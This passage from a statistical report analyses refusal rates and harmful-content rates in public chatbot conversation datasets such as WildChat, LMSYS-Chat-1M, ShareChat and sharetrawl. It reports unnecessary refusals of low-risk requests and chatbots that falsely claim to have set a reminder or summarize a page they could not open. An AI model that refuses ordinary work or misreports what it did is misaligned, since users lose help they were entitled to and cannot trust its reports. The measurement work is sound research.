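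Most of the ethical refusals aren't evidence of a clearly harmful request either. OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged the prompt in 1,859 of the 2,655 ethical refusals (70%). Ethical refusals of flagged prompts therefore made up only about 14% of all refusals (own calculation). An unflagged prompt can still be harmful, but Pasch reports that many of these were low-stakes requests, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games. An older version of the tool would probably have flagged even fewer of the refused prompts, because more than half of the flagged prompts had a flag for illicit activity, a category the tool lacked in 2023.

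Pasch's rates come from a small language model trained to classify replies using 3,500 hand-labeled examples. It chose the correct label out of five for 88% of test replies. Those replies came from comparisons in which at least one answer contained a typical refusal phrase, and only 41% of the labeled set were ordinary answers. Ordinary answers make up 87% of the full data, so the classifier has more chances to mistake them for refusals. If it did so for just 1% of them, about 15% of the refusals it counted would be false (own calculation).

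Voters disliked refusals, especially ethical ones, which won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. Ethical refusals did slightly better when the moderation tool had flagged the prompt, winning 11% of their comparisons instead of 7%. Ethical disclaimers scored high partly because many of them were compared with outright refusals. Against ordinary answers, they won 27% of the time.

### Refusals and failed jailbreaks

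A reply can avoid refusing and still be useless to an attacker, so subtracting the refusal rate from 100% doesn't give the jailbreak success rate. In the attack tests by Liu, Li and colleagues, most replies without a refusal phrase didn't help the attacker.

A chatbot can also refuse a jailbreak attempt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a request to browse the web. Refusal rates usually apply to single replies, while some measures of jailbreak success apply to whole conversations, so a conversation with one refusal and one flagged reply can count toward both.

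### Recorded refusals by model

Kireyev provides the most detailed refusal rates for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, having assembled refusal labels for 558,739 chatbot turns in 354,127 English conversations. GPT-5.4 mini was the main judge, with WildGuard as the fallback. The conversations form 19 samples from 15 models because Kireyev sampled some models more than once.

Nine samples are from LMSYS-Chat-1M and three are from WildChat's general traffic. For all but one of these, the table shows the share of chatbot turns that were refusals. The last column, calculated from Kireyev's counts, shows the share of refusals among first replies to higher-risk opening messages, which are those that OpenAI's moderation tool scored above 0.01.

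| Dataset | Model | Chatbot turns refused | Higher-risk openings refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Llama-2-13B-chat | 21.8% | 68% |
| LMSYS | Claude Instant 1 | 13.2% | 46% |
| LMSYS | Llama-13B (base) | 11.8% | 24% |
| LMSYS | Koala-13B | 10.1% | 37% |
| LMSYS | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1% | 34% |
| LMSYS | Vicuna-13B | 9.5% | 24% |
| LMSYS | GPT-4 | 8.0% | 30% |
| LMSYS | Vicuna-33B | 6.3% | 8% |
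| WildChat | GPT-4o mini | 5.7% | 13% |
| WildChat | GPT-4o | 4.2% | 9% |
| WildChat | GPT-4.1 mini | 1.9% | 2% |

Pooling these figures would not give an overall refusal rate for LMSYS-Chat-1M, because the sizes of Kireyev's samples don't match the models' shares of the site's traffic. Vicuna-13B handled about half of the site's conversations but accounts for only about 15% of those in the nine LMSYS samples (own calculation). Its 9.5% refusal rate is the best guide to how often a typical visitor was refused.

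Vicuna-33B refused least, even though its users sent an unusually large share of risky prompts. This supports the explanation that its replies were flagged so often because it had few restrictions and wrote what people asked for.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) report in *User preferences for large language model refusals* that proprietary models refuse more often than open-source ones in data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The difference is hard to see across all chatbot turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where GPT-4 refused less often than Vicuna-13B. It is clearer for higher-risk openings, of which Claude 1 refused 49%, although Llama-2-13B-chat, an open model, refused more than any proprietary model.

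Most refusals in the LMSYS samples were probably responses to prompts with little sign of risk. If Vicuna-13B refused in first replies at its overall rate of 9.5%, it refused about 2,050 opening messages, of which only 537 were higher-risk. By the same calculation, higher-risk prompts account for 30% to 42% of refusals by the other LMSYS models in the table and 87% of refusals by GPT-4o in WildChat (own calculation). Kireyev's definition of a refusal includes lack of ability, which may explain many of the LMSYS cases. Unnecessary caution may explain others.

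### Refusals of higher-risk prompts

The other seven samples contain only WildChat conversations with higher-risk openings, so their refusal rates don't describe WildChat as a whole.

| Model version | Chatbot turns refused | First replies refused (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 12.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 16.3% | 16.3% |
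| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.1% | 14.5% |

The GPT-4 versions rank in the same order on the tenth of prompts with the highest moderation scores. The March 2023 version refused 11% of those, the November version 42% and the January version 26%. OpenAI may have made the model much stricter during 2023 and then relaxed it, although the three versions also had different users.

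Llama-2-13B-chat refused 68% of all higher-risk openings and 69% of the riskiest tenth, so a slight sign of risk was apparently enough to trigger a refusal. Claude Instant 1 was more selective, refusing 46% of all higher-risk openings and 85% of the riskiest tenth.

### The rise for GPT-4 Turbo

Refusals can become more common without any change in the model. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of higher-risk prompts in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. Kireyev checked that nearly every conversation in this sample used the same version, and that the settings controlling the randomness of its replies stayed the same.

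The best explanation is that users' requests changed. Kireyev built a statistical model that predicts a refusal from the prompt's content and moderation score. Adding the date barely improved the predictions, as we would expect if similar prompts got similar treatment in November and March. A small group of users could have caused much of the rise, because the 36,410 conversations came from only 4,483 IP addresses.

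A change in WildChat's refusal rate may not reflect a change in a company's policy, because users' prompts may also have changed. Sending the model the same set of prompts every month would distinguish between these causes.

### Disagreement between the judges

Kireyev's two judges agreed on 89% of replies overall, but their agreement varied widely between models. High agreement is also easy to reach when most replies are obviously not refusals.

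The disagreement over refusals is most extreme for GPT-4o mini. In the higher-risk part of its general traffic, 978 replies were refusals according to GPT-5.4 mini or the fallback labels, but WildGuard classed 82% of them as compliance. The judges agreed on about 87% of all replies in this group, but on only about 15% of the roughly 1,140 that at least one of them classed as a refusal (own calculation). Kireyev suspects that GPT-4o mini gives many soft refusals, in which it declines one thing and offers another. The Beam researchers would call these replies pivots, and their human annotators also disagreed on them.

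The choice of judge also explains a discrepancy between the two tables. GPT-4o mini refused 13.3% of higher-risk openings in the general traffic but only 4.0% in the larger sample of higher-risk prompts, even though the model version and service were the same. By WildGuard's labels alone, the two rates are 4.6% and 4.5% (own calculation). This doesn't prove that WildGuard is right. People would have to read a sample of the disputed replies to settle that.

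GPT-4.1 mini has the opposite gap, with a refusal rate of 1.8% in general traffic and 14.5% in the larger sample. Repetition is a likely cause, since all 20,690 conversations in that sample came from 1,017 IP addresses. A few people or scripts repeatedly sending the same refused request could have raised the rate severalfold.

The 14.5% also depends heavily on WildGuard. Among replies that both judges labeled, WildGuard classified as refusals 38.5% of those that the main labels count as compliance. At that rate, using WildGuard alone for the whole sample would add more than 6,000 refusals, but it adds only 818. WildGuard must therefore have supplied the main labels for at least two thirds of the sample (own calculation), presumably because OpenAI's filter rejected so much of this explicit material.

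Meta trained Llama-13B, the base model, only to continue text and gave it no safety training, yet 11.8% of its turns count as refusals. It may have imitated refusals or apologies from its training text. It may also have gone off topic without answering, which a judge can mistake for a refusal.

The judges' labels suggest these replies were hard to classify. In the higher-risk group, WildGuard reversed 24% of the refusal labels and 28% of the other labels, raising the refusal rate from 24% to 39%. The two sets of labels agree on about 73% of the replies, compared with about 55% expected by chance (own calculation). The 11.8% is therefore better understood as the share of turns the judge labeled as refusals than as evidence that the model had rules to enforce. Some of the refusals counted for Vicuna and Koala, further-trained versions of LLaMA, may have the same problem, although the judges'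 labels differed less for them.

### Effect on whether users continue

Kireyev mainly wanted to estimate how refusals affect users, and did so by comparing near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of the 13 samples with enough data, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was too small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

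### Lower rates from a study of user feedback

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found far fewer refusals in the same two datasets, about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. To test whether refusals led users to give negative feedback, they took 1,000 turns from each dataset that led to negative feedback, 1,000 that led to positive feedback and 1,000 at random. Refusals were about equally rare in all three groups, so they concluded that unsatisfactory answers rather than refusals caused most of the complaints.

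Their method of counting refusals probably explains most of the difference from Kireyev's rates. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouped replies with similar embeddings into clusters, and looked for the cluster that showed refusal behavior. This method should easily find short stock refusals, because they resemble one another. A longer refusal that discusses the user's subject may resemble other replies on that subject and be grouped with them. For example, a reply that declines to open a web page and then explains how to scrape it could easily be grouped with programming answers.

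The samples may also omit refusals that ended the conversation, because a user has to write again to give feedback. The random turns had about the same refusal rate, so this omission probably had little effect, unless the researchers drew those turns from longer conversations too.

The gap is too large to be due to chance. An observed rate of 2.5% in 1,000 replies is consistent with a true rate of about 1.7% to 3.7% (own calculation), well below the 6.3% that Kireyev found for the least restrictive LMSYS model. The WildChat comparison is less direct because Kireyev's general-traffic rates cover three models that OpenAI released after the 2024 dataset ended. There is no matching rate for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations that make up most of that dataset.

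Labeling each reply separately fits the definition of a refusal better than clustering does, although the dispute over GPT-4o mini shows that it can overcount. The clustering result is best treated as a minimum that covers mainly formulaic refusals.

### Refusals for lack of ability

WildChat's service accepted and returned only text. The chatbot couldn't open links, run programs or remember earlier conversations, and users often didn't know this. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,429 English conversations containing Python code and found 450 in which a user expected an ability the chatbot lacked. Language models picked out candidates, and people reviewed all of them.

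The researchers then searched the chatbot's turns for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access". These are the results for the three most common expectations:

| What the user expected | Conversations | With a refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a web page or other online source | 221 | 25.3% |
| Working out a calculation | 85 | 25.9% |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% |

Overall, about 28% of these conversations contain a refusal phrase (own calculation, ignoring the few conversations that belong to more than one group). The researchers selected cases in which the chatbot had a reason to refuse, so this isn't a refusal rate for programming conversations in general. The conversations with a refusal phrase make up about 0.9% of all 11,429 conversations. The phrase search covers every chatbot turn, so it can pick up a refusal of something else, and it misses hints such as a note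 that the code may need adapting to the real page.

These refusals are unrelated to harm. One user asked for a picture of a mathematical function, and another asked for code to be copied to the clipboard. A study that treats every refusal as a safety event would count these refusals alongside refusals to write hate speech.

Often the chatbot didn't refuse when it should have. When a user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, it replied that it had set one. In another conversation, it summarized a documentation page it couldn't open and described a different method from the one on the page. O'Brien and colleagues found that, among the most common misconceptions, refusals were rarest where an answer was easiest to invent. A lower refusal rate can therefore mean that a chatbot fabricates more rather than helps more.

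Inability refusals also depend on the service as much as on the model. A model that declines requests to read web pages would have no reason to do so if the service connected it to a search engine. Comparing two services' refusal rates makes little sense without knowing which tools each one offered.

### Newer models on old prompts

All the rates so far are for refusals recorded in users' original conversations. Researchers also send old prompts to newer models and count how many those models refuse. This allows a fair comparison between models because each gets the same prompts, but no user saw the replies.

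In the largest example, researchers for the Beam report sent 100,000 WildChat prompts to 13 models. They used English conversations with a single user message and removed exact duplicates and prompts of more than 5,000 words. The refusal rate was 2.3% for Beam and ranged from 1.7% for two DeepSeek models to 4.3% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Pivots, which the researchers counted separately, added 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. With pivots included, the rates range from 2.3% to 5.2%, and Meta's Muse Glimmer has the highest rate instead of GPT-OSS-120B (own calculation).

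These rates are similar to the 1.9% to 5.7% that Kireyev found in WildChat's general traffic, but the methods differ, so the similarity doesn't show that newer models refuse about as often as older ones. The Beam researchers started from the release without flagged conversations, which removes many of the requests a model is most likely to refuse. Removing duplicates reduces the influence of scripts and persistent users. The two teams also used different judges, and Kireyev's had no separate category for pivots.

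Some refusals in the rerun may be responses to harmful prompts that remain in the filtered release, and others to requests for things the model can't do. For example, a prompt that asked GPT-3.5 to read a link in 2023 will fail again in a rerun if the new model has no web access.

Results are very different for prompts chosen for being harmful. Li and colleagues sent 200 such prompts to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. They took 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 132 from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partly in 4%, and a filter blocked another 2%. In the remaining 77% or so, the model itself declined or avoided the request (own calculation). Most models usually justified this by calling the request wrong or harmful, and less often by citing their own rules.

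The 77% combines both sources of prompts, so it isn't a refusal rate for LMSYS users' harmful requests. The researchers also kept only prompts that a safety classifier labeled unsafe and balanced them across 14 kinds of harm, whereas the real harmful requests that moderation tools flag are mostly sexual.

Beam's refusal rate varied widely with the choice of prompts. It refused or pivoted on 88.9% of harmful requests in its developers' own safety tests, compared with 3.4% of the WildChat prompts. It also failed to comply with 18.5% of the harmless requests in those tests, which were written to touch on sensitive subjects. A benchmark of such requests can therefore greatly overstate how often ordinary users are refused.

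A rerun on WildChat's Full release would be more informative. Researchers could send its prompts, including the flagged ones, to a newer model and have one judge label both the new and the recorded replies. Any difference in the refusal rate would then reflect the models and their settings.

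## Conversations that users chose to share

A conversation enters a shared-link corpus such as ShareGPT only if the user publishes a link to it and a collector later finds that link. Either step can raise or lower the proportion of harmful conversations in the corpus.

Yan and colleagues, who collected ShareChat, expect people to share mostly conversations they consider appropriate or valuable, which would lower the rate. The dataset page for *sharetrawl* lists other motives, such as finding a conversation funny or outrageous. Someone who gets a chatbot to insult a politician may publish the reply because it is offensive, and this would raise the rate.

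Suppose 5% of a service's conversations are harmful. If these are half as likely as other conversations to be published and found, they make up 2.6% of the corpus. If they are three times as likely, they make up 13.6%. In general,

share in the corpus = p × r ÷ (p × r + 1 − p),

where p is the harmful share on the service and r is how likely a harmful conversation is to reach the corpus relative to any other. Nobody appears to have measured r for any of these datasets.

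Embarrassment keeps fewer conversations out of shared-chat datasets than one might expect. A researcher scraped nearly 100,000 shared ChatGPT conversations that Google had indexed, and 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that they included discussions of relationships and confidential contracts. Google could index only conversations that users had marked "discoverable", according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of problems with AI systems. Another person who collected shared conversations, also quoted there, thinks most people who shared a link didn't expect strangers to find it.

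Yan and colleagues searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, for each chatbot's share links. A link posted on Reddit is more likely to be archived than one sent to a friend, so this method favors conversations that people wanted to make public.

Yan and colleagues see one advantage of shared conversations over logs, which is that people usually decide to share a link after the conversation. WildChat's users knew beforehand that researchers would record them and may have behaved better as a result. But WildChat contains a large amount of explicit fiction, which suggests that being recorded didn't restrain its users much.

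### ShareGPT and its cleaned copies

People used a Chrome extension to publish conversations on ShareGPT with one click. Creo and colleagues say the site encouraged people to share their "wildest ChatGPT conversations", and they group it with the DEF CON hacking events as a place where users may try to get around restrictions. But in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's tool flagged only 0.16% of user messages and 0.28% of ChatGPT's replies in the ShareGPT data.

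Flagged messages are rarer in ShareGPT than in WildChat, more likely because of several causes combined than because of selection alone. If both groups of users had typed the same things, flagged messages would have to be about 40 times less likely than others to reach the ShareGPT corpus (own calculation).

ShareGPT users shared a lot of practical work. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, used GPT-4 to label ShareGPT requests and found that 19.9% were for help with coding and 21.3% for help with writing. In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, a classifier put 6.7% under coding and 61.9% under writing. The categories don't match exactly, but the gap is wide. Fiction accounts for most of WildChat's flagged English conversations.

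Another is that Zhao and colleagues seem to have measured a heavily cleaned copy. Their copy has 94,145 entries, exactly the number in the copy that Ouyang and colleagues downloaded. The entries are pieces of about 51,000 English conversations, which someone had split to fit a limit on input length.

The *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* describes a rawer copy of about 90,000 conversations, scraped through the site's public interface before it closed. In *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data*, Deng, Zhao and Huang (2023) analyzed a copy of about this size and found that just over 70% of conversations were in English and about 6% in Chinese. The copy that Zhao and colleagues used is much more heavily English, with only 0.2% of exchanges in Chinese.

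Splitting conversations would lower the share of conversations that a tool flags, because a long conversation with one flagged message becomes one flagged piece and several unflagged ones. The share of messages flagged stays the same.

Removing refusals could matter more. The file that Ouyang and colleagues downloaded has a misleading name, because "unfiltered" describes the kind of model people wanted to train on it. In the discussion thread *sharegpt dataset*, the Hugging Face user winglian describes this copy as having fewer "as an AI model" replies. Developers remove such replies so that a model trained on the rest doesn't learn to refuse.

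*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, shows how thoroughly refusals can be removed from a dataset. The researchers searched 500 replies from each of ten training datasets for 227 refusal phrases. They found none in the one dataset labeled as stripped of refusals, compared with an average of 58 in the seven ordinary ones. A refusal rate from a stripped copy therefore mostly measures how thoroughly someone removed the refusals.

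The cleaning can also remove harmful requests, because deleting a whole conversation over a refusal also deletes the request that ChatGPT refused. Some code for cleaning ShareGPT data drops every conversation that mentions OpenAI or ChatGPT, which would remove many refusals that cite OpenAI's policies. The stripped dataset in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* also had fewer toxic replies, 2 in 500 compared with an average of 15 in 500 in the ordinary datasets, although a single dataset is weak evidence.

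Cleaning probably doesn't fully explain the lower rate. The copy's 0.16% rate amounts to about 530 flagged user messages. If the rate had started at ShareChat's 2.9%, the cleaning would have had to remove about 9,300 other flagged messages, or 95% of the original total (own calculation). That seems too many for a search aimed at ChatGPT's stock phrases. Running OpenAI's tool on the rawer copy would show how much the cleaning contributed.

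The remaining difference may come from how people understood sharing. ShareGPT's users were contributing to a public website, while many people who used a chatbot's built-in share button probably thought only the recipient would read the conversation. OpenAI's tool may also have changed between the two measurements.

### ShareChat

ShareChat contains 142,808 conversations from five chatbot services, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. Yan and colleagues ran Detoxify and OpenAI's tool on it, using the same Detoxify threshold as the WildChat researchers. The table shows the share of conversations in which each tool flagged at least one message. The Detoxify figures cover only the languages it supports.

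| Service | Conversations | Detoxify, either side | OpenAI, either side | OpenAI, user's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 11.6% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Grok | 14,415 | 12.9% | 11.0% | 7.1% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 946 | 11.1% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| All | 142,808 | 10.6% | 9.4% | 6.8% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that ShareChat is less toxic than earlier datasets. Each tool flagged about half as large a share of user messages in ShareChat as in WildChat, which supports this conclusion. The evidence is much weaker for LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose rate is only slightly higher than ShareChat's and comes from a small sample.

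Counting whole conversations reverses the order of those two datasets. OpenAI's tool flagged 9.4% of conversations in ShareChat and 5.4% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. One likely reason is that ShareChat's conversations are longer, averaging 4.62 exchanges compared with 2.02.

WildChat has no matching conversation-level figure; its 19.4% counts flags from either tool. The equivalent for ShareChat would be between about 11% and 20%, depending on how often the two tools flagged the same conversations (own calculation). *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinize chatbots' answers, compares samples from both datasets and warns that the differences combine the effects of collection method, geography and model version.

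ShareChat offers a partial test of whether people publish conversations to show off outrageous replies. In 2.6% of conversations, OpenAI's tool flagged only the chatbot's side, which is more than a quarter of all flagged conversations (own calculation). Some of these replies may have shocked or amused the user, but others are probably ordinary answers about violence or sex. So at most 2.6% of conversations contain an unprompted outrageous reply of a kind the tool detects.

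A few conversations can skew the figures for small services. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's individual replies, the highest rate among the chatbots, but that is only about 240 replies in 40 to 45 conversations (own calculation). A few long explicit stories could have put Claude at the top.

### How *sharetrawl* labels conversations

*sharetrawl* extends ShareChat to nine services. The version of 9 September 2026 has 244,484 conversations, and 31% of the links come from ShareChat's list. The maintainer found the rest by searching web archives, code repositories, forums, social media, records of security scans and public WeChat articles.

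The harm labels cover 243,997 conversations and come from two language models:

1. GLM-5.3 Flash, a cheap model, reads the whole conversation and gives it a score. Conversations that score below 5 go no further.
2. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger and more expensive model, reads the others, scores them from 0 to 100 and lists the categories of harm. A score of 50 or more counts as a flag.

Both models read long conversations in blocks of 40,000 characters, and each conversation receives the most severe verdict given to any of its blocks. The cheaper model screened out 151,783 conversations, so the more expensive one read only 38% of them all (own calculation). The more expensive model flagged 14,998, or 6.15% of all conversations.

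The first-stage model could reject harmful conversations before the stronger model sees them. To check, the maintainer had Opus 4.8 score 2,000 of the rejected conversations, and it flagged one. At that rate, the first stage missed about 76 harmful conversations. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 429, which would raise the overall rate to only 6.32%.

The check shows that the cheap model misses very little of what Opus 4.8 would flag. It doesn't test whether Opus 4.8's judgments are correct, and there are no human labels to compare them with. If Opus 4.8 mistakes satire for misinformation, the two-stage procedure won't correct it.

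The models label the user's messages and the chatbot's replies together, so the 6.15% also isn't a rate of harmful requests. It can include conversations in which a user asks a sincere question and gets a harmful answer. Labeling each message separately gives lower rates.

### Misinformation and sexual content

The most common categories in *sharetrawl* are very different from those in WildChat. The percentages below were calculated for this report and assume that the published counts cover only flagged conversations, as the dataset page implies. A conversation can fall into several categories.

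| Category | Conversations | Share of flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 12,564 | 84% |
| Deception | 6,807 | 45% |
| Defamation | 4,057 | 27% |
| Hate and harassment | 2,424 | 16% |
| Privacy | 2,253 | 15% |
| Sexual | 1,921 | 13% |
| Jailbreak | 1,173 | 8% |
| Illicit activity | 1,099 | 7% |
| Self-harm | 783 | 5% |
| Violence | 503 | 3% |
| Cyberattacks | 483 | 3% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | 326 | 2% |

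The jailbreak category covers about 0.5% of scored conversations (own calculation). The dataset page doesn't define the category, so it is unclear whether it includes failed attempts or tricks with a harmless goal. A harmless trick would probably score below 50 and go uncounted. People may also be especially likely to share a jailbreak that worked, so the 0.5% is weak evidence of how often users attempt jailbreaks in private.

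The flagged content in WildChat is mostly sexual. Misinformation doesn't appear among the flags because OpenAI's tool has no category for it, or for deception, defamation or privacy. A user could ask WildChat's chatbot for fake news stories without triggering a flag if the stories weren't hateful, violent or sexual.

The list also has a large effect on the total. Only 2,434 of the flagged *sharetrawl* conversations, or 1.0% of all those scored, have no misinformation label (own calculation). If the judge had ignored misinformation, the overall rate would be between 1.0% and 6.15%, depending on how many of the conversations with that label it would still have flagged for another reason.

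But the list can't be the reason sexual content is so much rarer in *sharetrawl*, because both lists include it. Even among the labels that correspond to the tool's 2023 categories (sexual content, hate and harassment, self-harm, and violence), only about a third are for sexual content (own calculation). Sexual labels apply to 0.8% of all *sharetrawl* conversations, whereas Gupta and colleagues' judge found sexual content in about 10% of WildChat's English conversations.

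Part of that gap may come from the judges' different criteria. The WildChat judge flagged explicit content, whereas Opus 4.8 rated harmfulness and may have scored a sex scene between adults below 50. *sharetrawl* also screens out sexual material involving children before publication. The rest of the gap probably reflects what users choose to share, since people seldom publish their erotica but may want to post a chatbot's support for a disputed political claim.

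### Differences between services

These are the rates for the nine services in *sharetrawl*:

| Service | Conversations scored | Flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 80,196 | 10.37% |
| Kimi | 989 | 9.20% |
| DeepSeek | 1,100 | 8.73% |
| Claude | 7,847 | 7.31% |
| Qwen | 1,148 | 4.97% |
| ChatGPT | 114,008 | 4.13% |
| Manus | 2,122 | 4.05% |
| Gemini | 18,925 | 3.49% |
| Perplexity | 17,662 | 2.28% |

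The table describes conversations that people published and a collector found, and both steps differ between services, so we can't conclude that Grok's users make harmful requests four or five times as often as Perplexity's. Grok is built into the social network X, where people can use a chatbot's answer to win a public argument. Perplexity works mainly as a search engine, and Yan and colleagues classed 63% of its user messages in ShareChat as requests for information.

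Misinformation accounts for most of Grok's high rate. At least 5,884 of Grok's 8,318 flagged conversations must have a misinformation label, because that many labels would be left over even if every flagged conversation on the other eight services had one. So at most 3.0% of Grok's conversations were flagged without that label (own calculation). The totals don't show whether the false claims came from Grok or from its users.

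The ranking of the services also depends on the dataset and the measure. Grok has the highest rate and Perplexity the lowest in both *sharetrawl* and the conversation-level results for ShareChat, but the services between them rank in a different order. In ShareChat, Gemini's rate as measured by OpenAI's tool is about the same as ChatGPT's and higher than Claude's, whereas in *sharetrawl* Claude's rate is about twice Gemini's.

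The overall rate depends on which services' links a collector can find. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of conversations in ShareChat but 47% in *sharetrawl*, while Grok accounts for 10% in ShareChat and 33% in *sharetrawl*. With ShareChat's mix of services and the same rate for each service, *sharetrawl*'s overall rate would be 4.5% instead of 6.15% (own calculation).

*sharetrawl* records where the collector found the link for 154,392 of the scored conversations, so researchers could, for example, compare ChatGPT links found on Reddit with those found in web archives. This would show how much the search method affects the rate for a single service. Measuring the effect of users' choices about what to share would require a sample of the conversations they didn't share, which only the companies have.

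## How labeling choices change the percentage

In WildChat's 2024 release, both moderation tools flagged the same 2.5% of chatbot turns, while at least one tool flagged something in 19.4% of conversations. Both percentages come from the same text and the same flags. The second is almost eight times the first only because it counts conversations instead of turns, includes users' messages and needs a flag from just one of the tools. Thresholds, tool versions and sampling can change a percentage just as much.

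### Turns and conversations

A conversation counts as flagged if any of its turns has a flag, so a long conversation has many chances to qualify. If flags fell on turns at random, the rates would be related by

conversation rate = 1 − (1 − turn rate)^(number of turns).

If every conversation has six turns and 5% of all turns are flagged, the share of conversations with at least one flag depends on how the flags are distributed. It would be about 26% if each turn's chance of being flagged were independent of the others. It would be only 5%, the same as the turn rate, if some conversations had a flag on every turn and the rest had none.

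The table compares the random case with the published rates. The third and fourth columns are own calculations.

| Dataset | Turns flagged | Turns per conversation | Conversations flagged if flags were random | Conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 2024 | 10.46% of user turns, 6.58% of chatbot turns | 5.1 | 36% | 19.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% of user turns, 4.12% of chatbot turns | 4.0 | 14% | 5.4% |
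| *sharetrawl* | 2.98% of all turns | 10.2 | 26% | 6.15% |

The estimates that assume flags are spread at random are somewhat too high because they treat every conversation as average in length. About 59% of WildChat conversations have only one exchange, and calculating those separately lowers the WildChat estimate from 36% to 33% (own calculation). That is still far above the observed 19.4%, so flags cluster within conversations.

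Flagged turns cluster most in *sharetrawl*, which has almost five flagged turns for every flagged conversation (own calculation). This comparison is approximate because Claude Haiku 4.5 did the first screening of single turns, while GLM-5.3 Flash did it for whole conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the final verdict in both cases, but it may judge a whole conversation differently from a single message.

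No fixed multiplier converts a turn rate into a conversation rate, because flagged turns are more concentrated in a few conversations in some datasets than in others. The conversation rate can even be lower than the turn rate. Suppose 99 conversations have two harmless turns each and one conversation has 100 flagged turns. Then 1% of conversations and 34% of turns are flagged.

### User turns, chatbot turns or either

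Of WildChat's user and chatbot turns combined, 8.5% were flagged (own calculation). The share of exchanges with at least one flagged turn is between 10.5% and 17.0%, depending on how often a flagged reply followed a flagged message (own calculation). In their introduction, Zhao and colleagues describe over 10% of "interactions" as toxic, which matches the 10.46% for user turns, but the rate for exchanges could be considerably higher.

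Models can also rank differently depending on whether the percentage counts flagged user messages or flagged replies. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 5.0% of GPT-4's conversations contain a flagged user message, compared with 3.2% of Vicuna-13B's. For flagged replies, the rates are 1.5% for GPT-4 and 2.7% for Vicuna-13B (own calculation from the counts of Zheng and colleagues). GPT-4's higher rate of flagged user messages reflects what its users sent, so it does not show that the model was less safe.

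Llama-2-13B-chat has the widest gap between flagged user messages (2.8% of conversations) and flagged replies (0.2%). Studying what people ask for requires the user-message rate, and studying what models produce requires the reply rate, because a combined rate mixes the two.

### Thresholds

The researcher or the tool's maker chooses a classifier's threshold, and different thresholds can produce very different percentages from the same scores. In an example from outside chatbot data, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective API to score about 99,000 sentences of web text (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*). The sentences came from a dataset whose makers had deliberately included many toxic ones. A threshold of 0.25 would flag 51% of these sentences, 0.5 would flag 25%, and 0.75 would flag 5% (own calculation).

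For Detoxify, Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 after some initial experiments, while Creo and colleagues and the maintainer of *sharetrawl* used 0.5. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns in WildChat at 0.1 and 1.69% of all turns in *sharetrawl* at 0.5. The threshold probably explains a good part of this fivefold gap, but not all of it, because the users and the sides of the conversation counted also differ. At 0.1, ShareChat's rate for user messages was roughly 4%, about half of WildChat's. Anyone who keeps the raw scores can report the share at both thresholds, which would show how much the choice matters for a given dataset.

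The lowest cutoff in this literature is Kireyev's 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation score. These are the shares of "risky" openings, those above the cutoff, in WildChat's general traffic:

| Model | Openings above 0.01 | Median score of those openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.2% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.0% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.6% | 0.40 |

A higher cutoff would lower these percentages. Half of GPT-4o's risky openings scored above 0.18, so a cutoff there would cut its share from 39% to about 20%. For GPT-4.1 mini, a cutoff at the median of 0.40 would leave about 41% (own calculations).

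The cutoff in Kireyev's study of refusals lets in many harmless prompts. This has little effect on that study, but it would greatly inflate a count of harmful requests. An anatomy exam question about the facial nerve qualified with a score of about 0.012, roughly the same as a request for Python code to destroy the world.

The ranking of the models also depends on the measure. GPT-4.1 mini has twice GPT-4o's share of risky opening messages, but a smaller share of its WildChat conversations were flagged (about 33% versus 39%). Kireyev's samples contain only English conversations and the risk score covers only the opening message, so the two results can differ without either being wrong.

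### Different tools on the same conversations

*sharetrawl* ran four labelers on single turns, which makes it a useful test of how much the choice of labeler changes the percentage.

| Labeler | Counts as a flag | Turns flagged | Turns scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Toxicity of 0.5 or more | 1.69% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | The tool's own flag | 2.79% | 57.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, then Claude Opus 4.8 | The judges' own flag | 2.98% | 98.7% |
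| Llama Guard 3 1B | Probability of "unsafe" of 0.9 or more | 4.80% | 79.9% |
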